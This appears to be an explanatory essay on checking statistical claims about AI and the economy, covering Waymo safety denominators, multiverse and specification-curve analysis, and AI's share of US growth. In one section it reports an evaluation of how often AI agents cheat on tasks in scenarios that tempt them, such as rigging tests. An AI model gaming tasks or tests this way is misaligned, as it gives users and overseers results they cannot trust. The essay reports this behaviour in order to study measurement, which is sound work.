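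A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with two groups of human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. The safety advantage therefore does not come mainly from comparing new robotaxis with old cars. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi, the best comparison would be with professional drivers, who may be safer or more tired than the average motorist.

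By early 2025 Waymo's researchers had data from 56.7 million miles of driving. Compared with the human benchmark, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's staff wrote or helped to write all three studies, but the reductions are so large that most reasonable changes to the benchmark would not eliminate them.

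The main independent criticism concerns deaths, which are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). For a result at the 95% confidence level, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

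n = −ln 0.05 / λ ≈ 3/λ

At the US average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths at that rate over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, so one death more or fewer in Waymo's record could not have shown whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued for the same reason that evidence of fewer injuries does not yet prove that driverless cars save lives. Fewer serious injuries do make fewer deaths likely, unless the cars fail in some rare and unusually deadly way.

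Miles without passengers also complicate the denominator. A robotaxi often drives empty to its next customer, and a crash on the way puts fewer people at risk, which lowers the rate of injury crashes per mile. That is a safety gain for the public, since fewer people are hurt, but a passenger who wants to know the risk of a ride should divide by miles with a passenger aboard.

### Cheating in tests designed to tempt

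Exposure is known in laboratory tests because the testers create it. The security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat at tasks across 25 scenarios, with the number of runs as the denominator.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
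| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Because every model faces the same scenarios, these rates allow comparisons between models that raw incident counts don't. Gray Swan's choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it could explain the order of models with similar rates.

Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% cheating rate comes from scenarios that tempt it to cheat, so it can't be applied directly to users' tasks. Nobody knows how often ordinary work offers a similar temptation. If one real task in ten did, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would cheat on 4,100 of every million tasks. If one in 1,000 did, it would cheat on 41. A software company whose agents often encounter tests they could rig might be close to the first case, and someone who uses the model to summarise letters would probably be below the second.

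An average over runs can also hide where the cheating happens. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A developer could probably fix the first model by finding out what is special about that one scenario. The second would be harder to fix, and a user couldn't tell which tasks to check. The share of the 25 scenarios with any cheating would distinguish the two models, since it would be 4% for the first and, given enough runs, 100% for the second.

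## Checks that show whether a trend claim is robust

An analyst can test a trend claim by varying the choices behind it, first one at a time and then in combination, to see whether the conclusion changes. The claim has to be stated exactly before the test begins, because a different start date may overturn "progress is now twice as fast" without overturning "progress has sped up."

### Moving the start date and dropping observations

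An analyst can check whether a trend depends on its starting point by refitting it from every possible start date, keeping the end date fixed, and plotting the estimated rate against the start date. The table gives these estimates for two invented series of eight yearly values. The first series doubles every year, except that its year 5 value is half what steady doubling would give. The second doubles once a year until year 5 and 1.5 times a year after that.

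| Fit starts in | Doublings per year if year 5 is a low outlier | Doublings per year if growth speeds up after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| Year 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Year 3 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Year 4 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Year 5 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Year 6 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Both series show faster growth when measured from year 5. Measuring from year 6 distinguishes them, because the rate falls back to 1.0 in the first series and stays at 1.5 in the second. A high rate that appears for only one or two start dates counts against a claim of acceleration. With real data, the plot also needs confidence intervals, which widen as the start date moves later.

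Another check is to leave out each observation in turn and plot the resulting estimates. If the analyst starts the first series in year 5, leaving out that year cuts the rate from 1.3 to 1.0, while leaving out any other year keeps it at about 1.3 or higher. Dropping a whole source, such as every model from one company or every task in one family, is often more informative because errors within a source tend to be correlated. If the conclusion reverses without one source, it depends on that source alone. Epoch AI used a version of this check when it compared curves for AI progress. It dropped single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, and kept a curve as a candidate if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

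### Predicting later data and trying false dates

One check is to fit the trend to data up to a cut-off date, predict the later values, and plot the errors. The errors support the trend if they fall on both sides of zero, and count against it if they fall on one side and keep growing. In the second invented series, a line fitted to the first five years predicts a value of 8 doublings in year 8, but the true value is 9.5.

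Repeating the test with several cut-off dates, as Epoch AI did, makes one odd value less likely to decide the result. For example, a line fitted to the first five years of the other series also predicts too low a value, 6.8 instead of 8, because the low value in year 5 tilts it downward. The claimed trend should also predict better than a simple alternative, such as the old rate continuing.

For claims that AI caused a change, a placebo date is more useful. Suppose an analyst fits a trend to ten years of employment data, extends it for four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and finds employment 4% below the trend. The analyst can repeat the calculation as though ChatGPT had come out in November 2000, November 2001 and so on up to 2018, and then plot all the gaps together. If k placebo dates produce m gaps at least as large as the real one, a rough p-value is

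(m + 1) / (k + 1)

If six of 19 placebo dates show gaps of 4% or more, counting the true date as well gives a p-value of 7/20, or 35%, so the method often finds such gaps without any effect from AI. The p-value is only rough because neighbouring windows share most of their years, and one recession can affect several of them. A variant of the test keeps the true date and changes the group, for example to occupations whose tasks AI can't yet do.

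### Level, contribution and share side by side

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' summary of the first official estimate. Consumer spending contributed 2.1 percentage points, or 140% of that growth, though it makes up about two-thirds of the economy. The share was so high because trade subtracted 1.0 point and inventories another 0.7.

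A table or chart with all three figures lets readers see this at once. A high share is weak evidence that a component "drove" growth if its contribution was about its usual size and the other components contributed little.

The same quarter shows why a second denominator is worth trying. GDP was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. BEA (2026) kept the quarterly rate at 1.5% in its second estimate, but Rainey gave it as 2.2% by late October. A contribution of 0.75 points would be 50% of the 1.5% rate, 36% of the 2.1% rate and 34% of the 2.2% rate. For a count, such as job cuts that employers attribute to AI, the second denominator might be all layoffs or all jobs. If a number is large relative to only one of several relevant totals, a claim that it is large needs to name that total.

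### Fixing choices before the data arrive

Because new models and GDP figures keep appearing, an analyst who spots a pattern in old data can test it on data nobody has seen yet. The analyst first writes down which series and observations to use, the start date, the denominator, which official estimate to use if revisions are likely, and what result would count against the claim. For example, someone who believes METR's 131-day doubling time could commit to refitting the trend on the next ten record-setting models, and to giving up the claim if the new doubling time exceeds 196 days.

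Registering an analysis plan in advance keeps analysts from choosing a rule because of its result, but the rule can still be arbitrary. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their audit of old models in academic papers before they ran it. They found that the median paper tested a model behind the frontier. That finding held up, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how they dated the tests.

### Multiverse analysis

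One-at-a-time checks miss cases where two choices matter only together. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed multiverse analysis, which runs all the reasonable combinations:

1. List each choice needed to turn the raw data into a data set, with the reasonable options for it.
2. Combine the options in every possible way, and delete combinations that contradict themselves.
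3. Run the same statistical analysis on every version.
4. Plot all the results, then arrange them in a grid by option to find the choices that matter most.

"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" tests a published claim under different combinations of data-processing choices. The claim was that women's religiosity and political attitudes shift with fertility during the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counted as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. In the first study, the options for these choices gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. The published analysis had found a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012), but the effect was significant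 in only seven of the 120 remaining versions. In the second study, it was significant in 88 of 210 versions.

The grid of results showed that much depended on how the analysis classified women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner". In the second study, the effect on social attitudes was usually significant if the analysis counted them as single, and disappeared if it counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed that choice and cut the first study's multiverse from 120 versions of the analysis to 40. Steegen and colleagues set no threshold at which a result becomes robust, so readers still have to judge which options are best.

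### The specification curve and its joint test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a different plot and a significance test in *Specification Curve* (2015), and later published them in *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The analyst lists the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another, then estimates them all and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. Marks beneath each estimate show which options produced it, so when an option's marks cluster at one end, that choice pushes the result up or down.

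The main example in "Specification Curve Analysis" is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Only 37 of the estimates were statistically significant, all in the predicted direction.

The number of significant results cannot be judged by the usual 5% rule, because the specifications use the same storms and their results are not independent. The joint test gets around this by creating data in which the claim is false:

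1. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes, so that only chance links names to deaths.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record a summary, such as the number of significant results.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled data give a summary at least as extreme as the real one.

In 425 of the 500 shuffles, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value is 0.85. The test also helps prevent readers from overinterpreting agreement among estimates. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but the p-value for that share is 0.16.

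In a second example, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés. In all 90 specifications, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back. About a quarter of the shuffled data sets also had all 90 estimates on the same side of zero, so the agreement in sign is weak evidence of an effect. But 85 of the 90 estimates were statistically significant, a count the shuffled data sets almost never reached (p < 0.002).

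Shuffling works in these examples because names were matched to storms and résumés largely by chance, but shuffling the release dates of AI models would destroy the trend being tested. To test for acceleration, an analyst can run every specification on artificial series with no break, like those used earlier to test a break chosen by eye. If the median change in slope across specifications is often as large in these series as in the real data, the evidence for acceleration is weak.

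The 2020 paper's supplement tests a related approach, resampling, on simulated data that violate the regressions' assumptions. Each ordinary regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test's false-positive rate stayed at or just above 5%.

Leamer's extreme-bounds method is an early relative of both techniques. It varies only the control variables and reports only the highest and lowest estimates, so one unusual specification can determine the result. The résumé experiment also suggested that applicants with Black names gained less from a better résumé. Only 79 of the 90 estimates had that sign, so the result would count as fragile under a rule based on the extremes. The joint test gave p = 0.03 for the median estimate and 0.13 and 0.16 for the other two summaries, which is still weak evidence for the effect. But when even the highest and lowest estimates agree,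 those two numbers are enough to give strong reassurance.

### When a bigger multiverse gives a worse answer

The main objection is that many specifications are not equally good. If there are five choices with two options each, and only one option is sound for each choice, then only one of the 32 combinations is sound. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, showed the danger with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raised depression by a known 0.20 on a standardised scale.

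The first analysis combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation from blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, giving 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and the significant results pointed in both directions. Most readers would conclude that inflammation had no reliable effect. The second analysis kept only the six specifications that the researchers could justify. All six were significant, with effects between 0.14 and 0.16. These were a little below the true effect of 0.20 because blood markers measure inflammation imperfectly.

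Those six specifications assume that fatigue is a consequence of both inflammation and depression, which was true in the simulation. If researchers instead believed that fatigue was a step between the two and controlled for it, their six would show no effect. Researchers could not tell from the data which belief was right, so careful selection made the disagreement clear but didn't settle it.

Unsound specifications can also make a wrong result look solid. Suppose an analyst estimates the number of missing jobs in 100 ways, and 90 of them extend a trend from the recovery after a recession. Most of the estimates will show a large shortfall because they share that flawed baseline.

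Del Giudice and Gangestad's remedy is to sort the options before combining them:

- Equivalent options, such as two ordinary cut-offs for outliers, belong in the same multiverse.
- An inferior option, such as a measure known to be much less accurate than another, usually belongs in none.
- Options that answer different questions, such as investment with and without imports, need separate analyses.

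When nobody knows whether two options are equivalent, they recommend examining each separately in an exploratory analysis. Such cases may be common, because Short and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory.

Sorting the options gives some freedom back to the analyst, who could call an inconvenient one inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad would require a written reason for every decision, which others can dispute. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, suggests asking other researchers to help list the options, since a lone analyst can miss some. Critics need the same checks. Bryan and colleagues (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, describe "null hacking", in which people repeating a study choose methods that make its result disappear.

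### AI's share of US growth in eight cells

Estimates of AI's share of US growth depend on at least three choices, each with two common options. Analysts can use a broad count of all information-processing equipment and software, or a narrow count of only computers, peripherals and software. They can subtract imports or not, and measure growth over a quarter or a year. These three choices give eight combinations. The quarterly figures below cover the first quarter of 2026, and the yearly figures cover the year to the second quarter, the closest match among published estimates.

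| Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Share of quarterly growth | Share of yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | No | 67% | 50% |
| Broad | Yes | about 0% | not published |
| Narrow | No | 56% | 44% |
| Narrow | Yes | 35% | 36% |

The 67% comes from JBizNews' *AI Drove Two-Thirds Of Q1 2026 GDP Growth*, which cites Bespoke Investment Group's count of 1.34 percentage points out of 2.0%. The cell below it reflects Econbrowser's finding that investment and related imports roughly cancelled out in every quarter it charted except the second of 2026. The 56% and 35% use estimates by Soto and colleagues, who also count data-centre buildings and power facilities. Knightley calculated the three yearly figures. Subtracting net imports lowered the share in his narrow count by 8 percentage points. Subtracting the same 8 points from his broad count would put about 42% in the empty cell, but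 that is probably too high because some of the extra equipment in the broad count is also imported.

The claim that AI investment supplied most of US growth fails in every filled cell that subtracts imports, and in one that doesn't. The claim that it supplied about a third holds only in the two narrow cells that subtract imports. Throughout the table, though, at least a third of growth came from something other than AI-related investment, and subtracting imports lowers AI's share under every definition and window.

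The first claim fails if the quarterly column uses the end of 2025 instead, when AI spending before subtracting imports was 150% of a very low growth rate. The second claim also holds in that quarter. It could have failed, because subtracting imports would raise AI's share in any quarter when those imports fell.

The two quarterly cells with imports subtracted look inconsistent, since a broader count of spending should not give a smaller share. They differ because their sources subtracted different imports, a fourth choice that the table doesn't show. Econbrowser subtracted imports of computers and chips, while Soto and colleagues subtracted only part of the trade in computers and their parts. When an analyst fills a multiverse from different publications, two cells can differ for reasons other than the choices in the row and column headings.

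Sorting the options also leaves fewer cells to compare. Figures with and without imports measure different things, US production and demand. The broad count is a worse measure of AI because it includes so much unrelated equipment. For AI's contribution to US production, that leaves the two cells in the bottom row, 35% and 36%. The median of the seven filled cells, 44%, measures neither production nor demand because it combines figures for both.

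Even "about a third" does not hold in every quarter. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the contributions of investment in computers and software and of imports of AI-related equipment roughly offset each other in the third quarter of 2026. BEA had revised both upward, so the higher investment estimate did not change that balance.

### Problems that no check can repair

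All these checks reuse the same data. If a survey misses small firms, or METR's estimates of how long people need for its hardest tasks are wrong, every specification will contain the same error, so the results may agree closely and still all be wrong.

An unrepresentative set of tasks causes a similar problem. The doubling time on software tasks may remain fast whichever start date is used and whichever model is left out, but that is little evidence about progress in nursing or management. Dropping one family of tasks at a time shows how much the result depends on the tasks in the set, but it can't show whether the trend holds for kinds of work that were never included.

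The checks also cannot correct a wrong causal explanation. A drop in hiring that begins in late 2022 might pass the placebo test and appear in every specification, yet higher interest rates, rather than AI, could have caused it. The analyst would need a comparison in which AI and interest rates would move hiring in different directions. Steegen and colleagues similarly call for better measurement and theory when results depend on arbitrary choices.

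### A checklist for readers who have only the headline

A reader who cannot answer the first four questions from the article cannot judge how large the effect is, even if the figure is accurate.

1. What did the analyst count? "AI investment" may include office software, and "AI adoption" may mean one use in two weeks.
2. When does the comparison start, and was that an unusually high or low point?
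3. Is the baseline a past value, a rival person or product, or a guess about what would have happened without AI?
4. What is the figure divided by? For a share of growth, look up total growth, and be wary if it is below about 1%.
5. How large is the effect in jobs, dollars or percentage points?
6. Would the claim still hold if the start moved by a year, or without the newest data point?
7. Does the evidence link the change to AI, or only show that it happened at the same time?
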